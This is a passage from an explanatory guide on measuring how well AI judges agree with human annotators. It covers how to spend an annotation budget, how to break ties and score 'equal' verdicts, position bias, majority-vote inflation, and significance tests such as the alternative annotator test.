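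Suppose a team can afford 3,000 votes from annotators who are correct 70% of the time, and one judge is truly five percentage points more accurate than another. With one vote per item, wrong labels shrink the expected gap between the judges to 2.0 points. With a majority of three votes per item, the expected gap is 2.8 points, but the team can test only 1,000 items, which makes the random error 1.73 times as large. Relative to random error, the gap is about 22% larger with single votes.

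*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found a similar result in experiments on ranking translation systems. Rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents.

Single votes are a poor choice for measuring how good an AI judge is in absolute terms. In the earlier example, the 90%-accurate judge agreed with single votes only 66% of the time. Single votes also can't show how often people agree or which items divide them.

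Studies that try to capture human disagreement therefore favour more votes per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest total votes needed to make a comparison between models repeatable. For every data set they tested, 1,000 votes or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but the best design almost always had more than ten annotators per item. Extra annotators helped most with measures that use the whole distribution of votes rather than just the most common label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also recommends more votes per item with such measures, and larger budgets when the analysis accounts for differences between individual annotators.

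A team can also save its extra votes for uncertain items. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that keeps collecting labels for an item until the estimated confidence in its combined label passes a threshold. A cap on labels per item keeps the hardest items from using up the budget.

A sensible compromise for testing an AI judge is to collect one or two votes on most items and five or more on a smaller subset chosen at random. If the subset contains only contested items, people will seem to agree less than they really do, and the judge will more easily match that lower rate of human agreement.

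## Breaking ties and scoring "equal" verdicts

Item 6 of the ten invented comparisons still has no gold label, because H1 chose A, H2 chose B and H3 called the responses equal. Researchers would call this a tie, but they also use "tie" for two other situations.

| Term | What happened | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "Equal" verdict | One rater preferred neither response | The responses are equally good, or the rater couldn't decide |
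| Split vote | Several raters voted and no label won | The raters have different standards, or some made mistakes |
| Flipped verdict | A judge changed its choice when the responses swapped places | The judge favours one position, or the responses are very close |

Many teams record all three as "equal", which can create a verdict that nobody gave. If two annotators firmly prefer A and two prefer B just as firmly, these teams record "equal" even though none of the four thinks the responses are equally good.

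A real "equal" verdict is evidence about the responses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 LMArena queries. The risk ratio for a draw, where 1 means no difference, was 1.37 for the easiest queries and 1.35 for the least subjective. On such queries, both models probably gave the same correct answer.

Forcing annotators to pick a side hides this information, as *BayesJudge* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose 55% of forced choices are for A. The same recorded votes could come from 55% of annotators preferring A and 45% preferring B, or from 30% preferring A, 20% preferring B, and the other half seeing no difference and choosing at random.

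### Breaking a split vote

Adding voters makes ties rarer but doesn't rule them out. An odd number of voters guarantees a winner only when there are two labels. With three labels, five votes can still split 2–2–1 (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges chose among three labels on two sets of 1,000 items, and the vote tied on 11 items in one set and 4 in the other.

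The table below shows how each remedy for item 6 changes the scores of the judge and H4, the held-out annotator. It uses the scoring rule of Bansal and colleagues. A rater gets 1 point for matching the gold label, half a point if either the rater's verdict or the gold label is "equal" but not both, and 0 for picking the opposite winner.

| Remedy | Gold label for item 6 | Judge | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|
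| Drop the item | None | 78% | 67% |
| Assign "equal" | "Equal" | 75% | 65% |
| Fixed order of labels, A first | A | 80% | 60% |
| Fixed order of labels, B first | B | 70% | 70% |
| Random draw | A, B or "equal" | 80%, 70% or 75% | 60%, 70% or 65% |
| Another annotator or an adjudicator | That person's choice | 80%, 70% or 75% | 60%, 70% or 65% |

Depending on the remedy, the judge either beats H4 by 20 percentage points or equals H4. One item can make this much difference because there are only ten. In general, the choice of label can move a score by at most the percentage of items with split votes.

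Bansal and colleagues drew the gold label at random when three annotators gave three different verdicts. This favours no label in the long run, but another draw could give a different score. If annotators split three ways on 50 of 500 items, the score of a judge that never answers "equal" would vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. A team can make the draw repeatable by fixing the random seed. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* does this in some of its analyses with a hash, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same arbitrary-looking number.

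**Assigning "equal"** to a tied item is easy to explain. It is reasonable if the label only means that the annotators had no collective preference, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the responses are equally good. It also favours judges that often answer "equal", because they get full credit on items where each annotator may have had a clear preference.

**A fixed order of labels** can break ties. Software often does this by accident, for example by returning the tied label that comes first alphabetically. The result is repeatable, but every tie favors the labels earlier in the order, so the error doesn't average out over a larger data set.

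**Adding another annotator** always settles a three-way split like item 6, because the fourth vote must match one of the first three. It may not settle a 2–2 split between A and B, because the fifth annotator could answer "equal". H4 can't cast the extra vote because H4 is the held-out annotator.

Adjudicators should review narrow wins as well as split votes. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 combinations of AI model and prompt voted on 12,726 machine-generated product labels, and experts reviewed only the 11.1% where the vote contradicted the original label. The winning label matched the final label 65.1% of the time when it had less than half of the votes, and 98.8% of the time when it had more than 85% but was not unanimous.

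**Dropping the item** avoids inventing a label but makes the test easier, as does keeping only unanimous items. It is acceptable if the team reports how many items it dropped.

When nobody can adjudicate, the best option is to average the score over all possible draws of the gold label, which requires no random numbers. On item 6, the judge would earn 1 point if the gold label were A, 0 if it were B and 0.5 if it were "equal", so it gets the average, 0.5. H4 also gets 0.5, so the judge scores 75% overall and H4 scores 65%. Zheng and colleagues did something similar in 2023, giving GPT-4 half a point for choosing A when the human votes were evenly split between A and B.

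These averages happen to match the scores for assigning "equal", but the two methods can differ. If the votes were A, A, B and B, a judge that answered "equal" would get full credit under the "equal" rule but only half credit from averaging.

A team can also report the range. The judge scores between 70% and 80%, H4 scores between 60% and 70%, and the judge's lead is between 0 and 20 points. The lead needs its own range because the label that helps the judge most hurts H4 most. On large data sets, the range is often narrow. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used data with 100 human votes per item, and 28 of 3,000 items had two labels tied for first place. Switching all 28 to the other label changed the AI panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

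### Five tie rules on the same votes

The range is much wider when there are only two votes per item, because every disagreement is a tie. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested five tie rules on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts voted on each comparison. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the expert label depended on the tie rule about half the time. For each rule, Jha compared the expert labels with the crowd labels and then ranked the six models by each set of labels.

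| Rule for two different votes | Expert and crowd labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, then B, then "equal" | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then "equal", then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then "equal", then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Always assign "equal" | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Keep only items where each pair of votes matches | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

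Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. The votes were the same throughout.

The 2.5% and 9.2% describe the same reversals as shares of different totals. If every split vote becomes "equal", two groups can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous. Both were unanimous on 2,885 comparisons, and 9.2% of those is about 265, which is 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons.

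The rule with the highest figure produces a winner even when the evidence is weak. Suppose the experts vote A and B while the crowdworkers vote B and "equal". Under this rule, the expert label is A and the crowd label is B, which counts as a reversal even though each group cast one vote for B.

Jha included the rule that reordered the leaderboard only as a hypothetical. Under this rule, B wins only if both annotators choose it, and the data leaned towards B by 1.78 to 1. The expert and crowd leaderboards then ranked four of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. The reverse rule, which favours B, changed nothing, so Jha attributes the result to the imbalance between A and B, not to the annotators. A team that uses a fixed order of labels should at least try the reverse order too.

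### Three ways to score an "equal" verdict

Even when every item has a gold label, researchers have to decide how to score an item when one side says "equal" and the other picks a winner. Exact scoring counts it as a mismatch and gives it no points. Half-credit scoring gives it half a point. Tie-excluded scoring leaves out every item on which either side said "equal".

The table below applies all three to the ten comparisons, with "equal" as the gold label for item 6.

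| Scoring | Judge | H4 | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Half credit | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Tie-excluded | 75% (6 of 8) | 71% (5 of 7) | 4 points |

H4 gains most from the lenient methods because three of its five mismatches involve an "equal" verdict, compared with one of the judge's three. Tie-excluded scoring also covers different items for H4 and the judge, because H4 answered "equal" on item 7 and the judge didn't.

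Exact scoring is best if the judge needs to recognise equally good responses, for example to decide whether a cheaper model is good enough. Half credit is better if picking the wrong winner is clearly worse than picking none. Tie-excluded scoring shows how often two raters choose the same winner when both choose one, but it needs to be reported with the percentage of items left out.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) ranks systems by counting an "equal" verdict as half a win for each system, which is easy to confuse with giving half credit for agreement. Suppose system A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 30 and the other 30 are "equal". A's win rate is 55% with half-wins and 57% without the "equal" verdicts.

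Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops "equal" verdicts and describes the result as a best case, partly because these verdicts are most common between closely matched systems. Lee's rule of thumb is that a 90% chance of detecting a difference takes about 2.63/δ² decisive votes, where δ is the win rate's distance from 50%. For A's win rate of 57.1%, that is about 515 decisive votes. Since 30% of the votes are "equal", the team would need to collect about 736 votes in total.

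### The judge that always says "equal"

Half-credit scoring has a serious weakness. Let t be the share of gold labels that are "equal". A judge that answers "equal" every time gets full credit on those items and half credit on the rest, so its score is:

t + 0.5 × (1 − t) = 0.5 + 0.5t

This judge scores 60% without reading anything if 20% of gold labels are "equal", and 70% if 40% are. Two of the gold labels in the ten comparisons are "equal", so it would score 60% there, only five points less than H4. Exact scoring would give it 20%, and tie-excluded scoring would leave no items to score.

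Half credit also rewards a judge for hedging with "equal". Suppose a judge correctly estimates that the gold label has a 45% chance of being A, 30% of being B and 25% of being "equal". Answering A earns 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575 points on average, while answering "equal" earns 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. "Equal" is the better answer whenever the gap between the chances of A and B is smaller than the chance of "equal". Under exact scoring, the best answer would be A.

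Bansal and colleagues' scores of 62.7% for held-out human verdicts and 60.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo both used half credit, so they should be compared with this baseline. When the team compared people's rankings with their ratings, at least 17.5% of the 500 ranked pairs came out as "equal". If the gold labels had the same share, a judge that always said "equal" would have scored at least 58.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo would then be less than two points better than that judge, and the human verdicts only about four points better.

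Any half-credit score should therefore appear next to 0.5 + 0.5t. It also helps to score "equal" verdicts separately, with two measures from Deutsch and colleagues. Precision is the share of the judge's "equal" verdicts that match the gold label, and recall is the share of "equal" gold labels that the judge matches. In the ten comparisons, the judge gave one "equal" verdict, which was correct, and missed the "equal" gold label on item 6, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

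Low precision can be a sign of a badly written prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested judges on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one had a gap in its supporting evidence. Human annotators called 9% of these pairs equal. When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first and ignore how citations looked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 42% of the pairs equal and DeepSeek V4-Flash 33%. The precision of these "equal" verdicts was only 12% and 15%, respectively. With an even stricter prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer just 2% of the time. The instructions stopped the judges from rewarding decorative citations but also made them miss real differences.

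Other judges give "equal" verdicts too rarely. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons as ties. It picked the opposite winner from the human voter 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that checked responses for key facts, but it also matched more of the voters' clear preferences (2,298 compared with 1,862).

### MT-Bench with and without ties

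The best-known agreement figures for AI judges exclude ties. In their 2023 study of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues reported agreement for all votes and for decisive votes, where neither side called a tie. If GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped order, they counted it as a tie. The number of votes is in brackets.

| Votes | Chance | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
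| First turn, all | 33% | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) |
| First turn, decisive only | 50% | 85% (859) | 81% (479) |
| Second turn, all | 33% | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) |
| Second turn, decisive only | 50% | 85% (864) | 82% (474) |

The familiar figure of 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out over a third of the votes compared. When all votes on second-turn answers are included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them.

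The first-turn counts also show that raters often disagreed about ties. GPT-4 and the person matched on about 886 of the 1,343 votes, and on about 730 of those they picked the same winner. They both called a tie on the remaining 156 or so, which is about 32% of the 484 votes where at least one of them did. Between two people, the figure was about 27%.

Half-credit scoring of the same counts would give about 78% for GPT-4 and 75% for people. So GPT-4's first-turn agreement with people could be 66%, 78% or 85%, depending only on how the researchers score ties.

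Some of the disagreement about ties probably came from differences in how people and GPT-4 judged the pairs. People voted under instructions to use the tie button sparingly, but GPT-4's prompt had no such instruction. GPT-4's ties also included verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped, whereas people saw each pair in only one order.

Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. Zheng and colleagues also compared judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. On decisive votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time and Claude 84%. But GPT-4's figure covers 63% of the votes, and Claude's only 48%. With every vote included, agreement fell to 64% for GPT-4 and 53% for Claude.

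Recent studies still find much higher agreement when ties are left out. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties included and 82% to 91% without them. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI can rebuild scientific figures in PowerPoint, reports 72.4% agreement between its judge and people's decisive votes. With ties included, agreement was 51% to 53% and kappa was 0.25 to 0.28. The judge gave scores, so the team had to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Thresholds of 0, 2 and 5 points gave almost the same result.

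### When swapping the order creates a tie

Zheng and colleagues introduced a cautious rule for position bias, in which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, describes a more lenient version, which differs when only one order produces a winner.

| Verdict in one order | Verdict after swapping | Cautious rule | Lenient rule |
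|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| A | "Equal" | "Equal" | A |
| "Equal" | "Equal" | "Equal" | "Equal" |
| A | B | "Equal" | Unresolved |

With some judges, most ties come from the rule that counts a pair as a tie when the judge picks different winners in the two orders. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open-weight models judge 4,656 pairs in both orders. The models answered "equal" only 3.4% of the time on average, but they picked different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs, from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2. The team scored each of these pairs as a tie.

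Ordinary randomness can't explain a flip rate above 50%. Suppose a judge chooses one particular response with probability p in each order, independently. Its verdict flips if it chooses that response in only one of the two orders, which has probability 2p(1 − p) and is never more than 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q flips whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's flip rate fits a judge of this second kind that picks the first response about 88% of the time.

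Scoring flipped pairs as draws cancels this kind of position bias, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs. Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favour models from their own family, and found an advantage of 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 points on pairs where the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. They don't treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate, because some judges contribute more of the stable pairs than others.

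A tie is a fairer description when a verdict flips because the responses are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, GPT-5.4-mini compared the readability of school texts, with each pair presented in both orders. It kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that teachers had placed furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of all pairs, yet its overall ranking of the texts correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. Its few stable verdicts were mostly on pairs with a clear difference.

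A team can check whether the order caused a verdict to flip by asking the judge again with the order unchanged. In the image-editing study, Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap but on only 10.5% when asked the same question twice, so most of its flips came from the order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports order-sensitive pairs as a separate group instead of averaging them with the others.

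Recording flipped verdicts as "equal" is especially risky with half-credit scoring. A judge that always picks the first response flips on every pair, so all its verdicts are recorded as "equal". If 20% of gold labels are "equal", it gets full credit on those and half credit on the rest, for a score of 60%. Bansal and colleagues used both rules for GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings, so the model's 60.5% score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its verdicts flipped.

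## Testing whether an AI judge agrees as well as another person would

Comparing an AI judge's agreement score with a person's is fair only if both are scored against the same gold labels. A common mistake is to measure the judge against a majority vote and people against each other. This favours the judge, because a majority vote is easier to match than a single person's label.

### The majority effect

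Suppose each item has two possible answers, and each person independently picks the more popular one 75% of the time. Two people will both pick the popular answer 56.25% of the time (0.75²) and both pick the other 6.25% of the time (0.25²), so they will agree 62.5% of the time.

If each person independently picks the more popular of two answers 75% of the time, the majority of three people picks it in 0.75³ + (3 × 0.75² × 0.25) = 84.4% of cases. A fourth person therefore matches the majority (0.75 × 0.844) + (0.25 × 0.156) = 67.2% of the time. The fourth person is no better than the other three, but agrees with the majority more often than with any one of them because the majority picks the popular answer more often.

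| Votes behind the gold label | Agreement of one more person | Agreement of a judge that always picks the popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 89.6% |

Suppose an AI judge behaves exactly like one more person. It agrees with the majority of three people 67% of the time, while two people agree with each other 62.5% of the time. A team that compares these figures will conclude that the judge beats humans by almost five points, even though a fourth person would also score 67% against the majority. A judge that always picks the popular answer does beat a fourth person, by 17 points, but comparing its score with the 62.5% inflates that lead to 22.

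The effect is large in real data too. In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with single annotators 59.7% of the time and with the annotators' majority 68.6% of the time. If two annotators agreed with each other on, say, 60% of items, GPT-4 would look about as good as a person by the first figure and much better by the second.

A team can fairly compare an AI judge with a human annotator in two ways. It can compare how often the judge agrees with individual people to how often people agree with each other, or it can score both the judge and a held-out person against the majority label of the remaining people.

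### One held-out annotator

Bansal and colleagues made the second kind of comparison in 2023. They set each gold label from three people's verdicts and held out a fourth person.

| | Held-out person | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings: agreement with the gold label, with half credit for "equal" | 62.7% | 60.5% | 500 |
| Ratings: average distance from the gold label, in points | 1.08 | 0.9 | 1,000 |

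GPT-3.5-Turbo looks almost as good as a person at ranking and better than a person at rating. The design avoids the majority effect, but neither result is strong evidence that the model judged as well as a person.

The ranking scores are low for a measure that gives half credit. When the team combined three human votes per pair to compare rankings with ratings, 30.9% of the pairs came out as "equal". If the gold labels had the same share, a judge that always said "equal" would score about 65%, more than either the person or GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The earlier estimate of at least 58.8% counted only some of these "equal" labels.)

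GPT-3.5-Turbo also rated pairs "equal" far more often than people did, on 47.1% of the 42,000 pairs it ranked. Guessing at random in the model's proportions would score about 57% under half credit, only three points below its actual 60.5%. For people, guessing in the gold label's proportions would score about 55%, nearly eight points below their actual 62.7%. The human verdicts may therefore contain much more information than the two-point gap between people and the model suggests. With 500 pairs, though, each score has a margin of error of up to four points, so even the order of the two scores is uncertain.

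The ratings have a different problem. When the gold score is the average of three people's scores, a rater who stays near the middle, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did, has an advantage. Suppose real differences between responses account for 40% of the variance in one person's scores, and personal error for the other 60%. If the total variance is 1, the average of three people's scores has a variance of 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, so a rater who always gives the overall average score has a mean squared distance of 0.6 from the gold score. A fourth person has a larger mean squared distance, 0.6 + 0.6/3 = 0.8, because that person's own error is added to the error left in the average.

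In this model, a constant rating has a smaller typical distance than a single person's rating whenever that person's reliability is below 0.5. At a reliability of 0.4, the distance is about 13% smaller. Applied to the reported 1.08 points, that reduction would give a constant rater a distance of roughly 0.94, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.9. The real reliability may have been higher, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings were uninformative. Scoring a constant answer on the same 1,000 responses would show how much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's advantage came from staying near the middle.

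### Holding out each person in turn

The result also depends on which person a team holds out. In the ten invented comparisons, H1, H2 and H3 set the gold label and H4 was the benchmark, but any of the other three could have been the benchmark instead. With H4 held out, exact scoring and item 6 dropped, the judge beat H4 by 78% to 56%.

| Held-out person | Person's score | Judge's score | Judge's lead |
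|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| H2 | 56% | 56% | 0 points |
| H3 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| H4 | 56% | 78% | 22 points |
| Average | 48% | 63% | 16 points |

The judge ties with H1 and H2 but beats H3 by 40 points on the same verdicts, because the people who set the gold label change with the benchmark. The judge mostly agrees with H1 and H2, who can outvote the one other person setting the label when H3 or H4 is the benchmark. When H1 or H2 is the benchmark, H3 and H4 have two of the three votes.

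Averaging over all four people removes the arbitrary choice and needs no new data, because the team already has the votes. The individual rows are still worth reporting, because an average lead of 16 points could also describe a judge that is slightly better than everyone, while this judge is level with two people and far ahead of one.

On crowdsourcing platforms, the "fourth annotator" is often a different person on each item. Bansal and colleagues had four verdicts per pair from a pool of 13 rankers, so their human score reflects a mix of people. Such a score is less sensitive to one unusual person, but it can't show whether the judge does better than most of the pool or only its weakest members.

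### The alternative annotator test

Holding out each person gives several comparisons, and a team then has to decide whether they add up to a case for using the judge. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a rule for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people and the judge label the same random sample of items.
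2. Hold out one person. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label matches the judge's, and do the same for the held-out person.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person (ρ_judge) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
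5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every person, and correct for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of people against whom the judge's result is significant. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

For ratings, step 2 uses the root mean squared distance from the remaining people's scores. The test needs no gold label, so nobody has to choose a tie-breaking rule. On item 6, for example, the judge's A and H4's B each match one of the other three people, so the item counts as a tie between the judge and H4.

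The test statistic in step 4 is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

For each item, d is 1 if the person did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 if they tied. Across the n items, d has mean d̄ and standard deviation s. A strongly negative t favours the judge.

| Held-out person | Judge better | Person better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 item | 1 item | 8 items |
| H2 | 1 item | 1 item | 8 items |
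| H3 | 6 items | 1 item | 3 items |
| H4 | 3 items | 1 item | 6 items |

Ten items are too few for the t-test, so suppose the same pattern held over 100. With ε = 0.1, the judge's results against H1 and H2 each have t = −2.2 and a p-value of 0.014, and the p-values for H3 and H4 are much smaller. The recommended correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, sorts the p-values and compares each with its own threshold. For four tests, the highest threshold is 0.024. The largest p-value, 0.014, is below it, so all four results count as wins and ω is 1.

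The judge tied with H1 and H2, and the allowance turned those ties into wins. With ε = 0, it would beat only H3 and H4, giving ω = 0.5, which is still a pass.

Calderon and colleagues also average ρ_judge over the held-out people to compare different judges. In the example, this "average advantage probability" is 0.9, because the judge does at least as well as each person on nine items out of ten. This figure counts ties, so it doesn't mean that the judge wins 90% of the time. Most of those nine items are ties with H1 and H2, who each also score 0.9 against the judge.

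### Sample sizes and results

The team recommends 50 to 100 items. A t-test needs at least 30. For fewer, the team suggests the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. The number needed depends on ε. In most of their data sets, the best model began to pass with fewer than 100 items at ε = 0.2, but it typically needed 100 to 150 at ε = 0.1.

They tried the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models couldn't process images, so they were run on only eight of the data sets. The results below are for prompts without worked examples.

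| Data set | Task | People | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Infer star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions about climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Describe images of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Say how two words are related | Crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
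| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | Crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Compare chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 cases. They did best at reading restaurant reviews and worst on the two tasks that most resemble an AI judge's usual work, comparing chatbots (MT-Bench) and rating summaries (SummEval). When four worked examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only data set that no model passed.

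That result doesn't necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can fail the test because the evidence for replacing people is too weak, even if it is no worse than they are. The MT-Bench sample had 120 items and about two annotators on each, so holding out one person usually left only one other to compare with. GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out person on 77% of items but didn't win significantly against any annotator.

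Results can also differ between criteria within one data set. On the skin lesions, all the tested models passed for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that needs a judge for several criteria should test it on each criterion separately.

### The judge that would score best

Calderon and colleagues proved that a judge gets a perfect average advantage probability of 1 if it always returns the majority label, or the average score for ratings. In the proof for labels, the judge ties with the held-out person if that person chose the majority label. If they chose another label, that label had at most as many votes as the majority label and loses one when they are held out, so the judge wins.

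The average works in a similar way for ratings. Suppose three people score a response 2, 6 and 7, and the judge gives it the average, 5. Holding out the person who gave a 6 leaves 2 and 7. The root mean squared distance from those two scores is 2.55 for the judge's 5 and 2.92 for the person's 6. The judge's score is also closer than the held-out person's when either of the other two is held out, even though nobody gave the response a 5.

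The test therefore rewards predicting what the group will say. If the whole group makes the same mistake, the ideal judge makes it too.

Rare labels can let a poor judge pass the test. In SummEval, the majority score for factual consistency was 5 on 89% of summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the held-out person on nearly every item. Similarly, Mistral, a small open-weight model, passed only on consistency, where it gave mostly 5s, as people did. It had the highest average advantage probability on SummEval, 0.62, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's.

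To correct this, they weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. This makes the effective sample much smaller. If the majority score is 5 on 89 of 100 summaries, 2 on seven, 1 on two, and 3 on two, the 100 weighted items carry about as much statistical information as 14 equally weighted ones.

### Does the allowance let worse judges pass?

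With ε, a judge can be worse than every person and still pass. Suppose three experts label 150 items. Compared with each expert, the judge does better on 10% of items, worse on 20%, and equally well on the rest. With the recommended ε of 0.2 for experts, the p-value is 0.012 in all three comparisons. This is below the highest corrected threshold of 0.027, so the judge counts as winning against all three experts.

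Calderon and colleagues reply that ε is meant to allow this. A judge is much cheaper and faster than a person, so a slightly worse one may still be the better choice. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts are the most expensive. They accept other values if researchers can justify them by the price of annotation or how serious mistakes would be, and they advise a smaller ε when people often disagree. They recommend setting ε to 0 to test whether a model outperforms people.

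Some allowance also makes sense statistically, because with ε = 0 a judge must be demonstrably better than a person to pass, and one that is exactly as good will nearly always fail. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug is as good as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they set a margin in advance and test whether the new drug is worse by less than that margin.

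These arguments justify an allowance but not the suggested values. Teams often hire experts because mistakes have serious consequences, and those are the tasks where the default allows the most losses. The choice of ε can also decide the result. In the team's experiments, almost every model passed on almost every data set when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05.

A team could report the smallest ε at which its judge passes. For the judge that loses twice as often as it wins, that value is about 0.19, and readers can decide whether the savings justify an ε that large. Readers also need to know how well the human annotators agreed with each other, since a judge can pass because it was compared with careless annotators.

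### Replacing one vote in a panel

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each vote, and each person has to label enough items for a t-test. Many preference data sets don't meet these conditions. *AltRA-Test*, the 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, requires only three or more votes per item. It draws several hundred bootstrap samples of the items. For each sample, it picks three human votes per item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's vote and recalculates alpha.

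Its allowance depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, it lowers alpha by less than the margin or doesn't lower it at all.

The researchers chose the value 0.1 by simulating judges that were more or less accurate than people. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the better judges and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better judges. In one set-up, where people tended to make the same wrong choice but the judge didn't, AltRA-Test passed 2% of worse judges, while the older alternative annotator test with ε = 0.1 passed 18%.

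When 18 models were tested on real data with one standard prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and data set passed. Choosing the best of up to five prompts for each combination raised this to 95, though some of the increase may be luck, because each model had several chances to pass. A team that tries several prompts should use some items to choose the prompt and different items to run the test.

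One data set, CIFAR-10H, has known correct answers. People labelled its small photographs correctly 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when a task has right answers, but not that it works for questions of taste.

The margin becomes too generous when people barely agree. In simulations with human alpha below 0.05, a judge that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. It never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, and the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own preference data sets are below that threshold. In one that compares synthetic voices, human alpha was 0.01, so replacing a person with almost any judge would make little difference to the measured agreement.

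### Testing for equivalence

Both tests are one-sided, so a judge that matches the consensus much better than people do passes easily. Some researchers instead want a judge that behaves like a typical person, including in how often it disagrees with others. They need an equivalence test, which a judge fails if it differs too much from people in either direction.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed a "Statistical Turing Test". They calculate alpha for a group of people, replace each person in turn with the AI, and average the new alphas. Two one-sided tests then check whether this average is within a set margin of the original alpha in either direction. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, so it reflects how much alpha varies between human groups.

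The team tried this with GPT-4o mini on MovieLens film ratings and on PolitiFact judgments of whether political statements about COVID-19 were true.

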